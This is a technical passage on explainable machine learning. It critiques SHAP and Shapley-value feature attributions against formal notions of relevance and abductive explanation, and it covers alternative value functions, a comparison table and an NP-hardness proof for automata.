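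*Towards trustable SHAP scores* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2024) gives a smaller example with numerical outputs, which can be written as a function of two-symbol strings with f(aa) = f(ab) = 1, f(ba) = 3/2 and f(bb) = −1/2. For the input aa, the first symbol alone fixes the output at 1. Yet under the uniform background its SHAP score is 0, while the irrelevant second symbol has a score of 1/4.

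The objection is about exact scores, so computing them more accurately doesn't answer it. Switching to baseline scores doesn't help in general either. For example, the final "b" of aab scores 0 when the reference string is bbb, although both abductive explanations contain it.

### Averages and guarantees

One reply is that Shapley scores have a different purpose, which is to measure changes in the average output. Knowing that a string starts with "a" raises that average, so the first symbol of aaa deserves a positive score by that standard, even though the string contains no "ab". The positive score doesn't violate the Shapley axiom about features without influence, because this position does change v. The axiom also doesn't imply the converse, that a score of zero means no influence.

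Huang and Marques-Silva (2023), in *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, anticipate the objection that the two measures may not be comparable. They answer that irrelevant features never appear in minimal adversarial examples, the smallest changes that flip a decision. This is true but adds little, because such a change is by definition a contrastive explanation. It confirms that relevance is the right notion for someone who wants to flip the decision, but it doesn't show that every question about importance is about flipping the decision.

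Relevance has limitations too, since it doesn't account for how likely the fillers are. Suppose a string of 20 symbols starts with "a" and contains "ab". If we keep only the first symbol, just one of the 524,288 ways to fill the rest avoids "ab", namely all "a"s, but that one string is enough to make the pattern insufficient. For numerical outputs, relevance also depends on which outputs count as the same. Létoffé and colleagues set a tolerance of 0.5 in their example, which would make 3/2 equal to 1. The second symbol would then guarantee the output by itself, and the example would fail. The example works with any smaller tolerance, and Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, require exact equality.

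The reply therefore justifies what the scores measure, but not how people often use them. Someone who reads a score of zero as "this symbol could be anything" will sometimes be wrong.

### Changing the value function

The other reply keeps Shapley's formula and replaces the value function v. The critics now take this position themselves. In both papers, Létoffé and colleagues blame v rather than the formula.

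Létoffé and colleagues' milder proposal is to explain whether the model's output matches the one it gave for the original input, instead of explaining the output itself. On six small decision trees with 112 possible inputs, the standard SHAP software ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one 43 times, and the modified version never did. But these trees came from earlier work on such failures, and all have more than two classes. They acknowledge that the change does not help with yes-or-no decisions. The scores for aab stay the same, and those for aaa only change sign.

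The stronger proposal sets v(S) to 1 if the positions in S guarantee the decision and to 0 otherwise. A position then scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant. Cuartas Granada and colleagues use a simpler measure with the same property, called formal feature attribution, which is the share of abductive explanations that contain the position. The table compares the two with the original scores:

| Measure | aab | aaa |
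|---|---|---|
| Shapley score of the average output | 1/8, 0, 3/8 | 1/8, −1/4, −3/8 |
| Shapley score of the guarantee | 1/6, 1/6, 2/3 | 0, 1/2, 1/2 |
| Share of abductive explanations | 1/2, 1/2, 1 | 0, 1, 1 |

Both replacements remove the failures. They also treat the first two symbols of aab as equals, which is right for guarantees, since either one completes the pattern together with the "b". However, of the two, only the first "a" raises the average output on its own.

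The drawback is that these scores are harder to compute. Any algorithm that computes them also determines which features are relevant, and *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (2022) proves that deciding relevance is NP-hard even for decomposable deterministic circuits, for which the original scores are tractable when the features are independent.

Deterministic automata have the same problem, as a reduction from satisfiability shows. Given a logical formula, let the input consist of a selector, a target, and two symbols for each variable, one standing for "true" and one for "false". The automaton works as follows:

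- If the selector is unchanged, it accepts.
- If the selector names a clause and the target is unchanged, it accepts when at least one symbol that satisfies the clause is unchanged.
- If the selector names a clause and the target has changed, it rejects when every variable has at least one changed symbol.

The target is relevant if some set of other positions guarantees acceptance only when the target is added. Such a set can't include the selector. It must keep a satisfying symbol for every clause, so that acceptance is guaranteed with the target, and it must never keep both symbols of a variable, so that acceptance isn't guaranteed without the target. Such a set exists exactly when the formula is satisfiable, and the automaton has polynomially many states. So finding one abductive explanation for an automaton is easy, but deciding whether a particular position belongs to any such explanation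 is NP-hard, and so is computing either replacement score.

Small automata are an exception. Testing a pattern only requires tracking the set of states the automaton could be in after each symbol, and an automaton with s states has at most 2ˢ such sets. Using these sets as the states of a larger automaton turns the guarantee into a product of matrices, so the polynomial method for baseline scores applies. The larger automaton has at most eight states for "contains ab", however long the input, but could have more than 33 million for an extracted automaton with 25 states.
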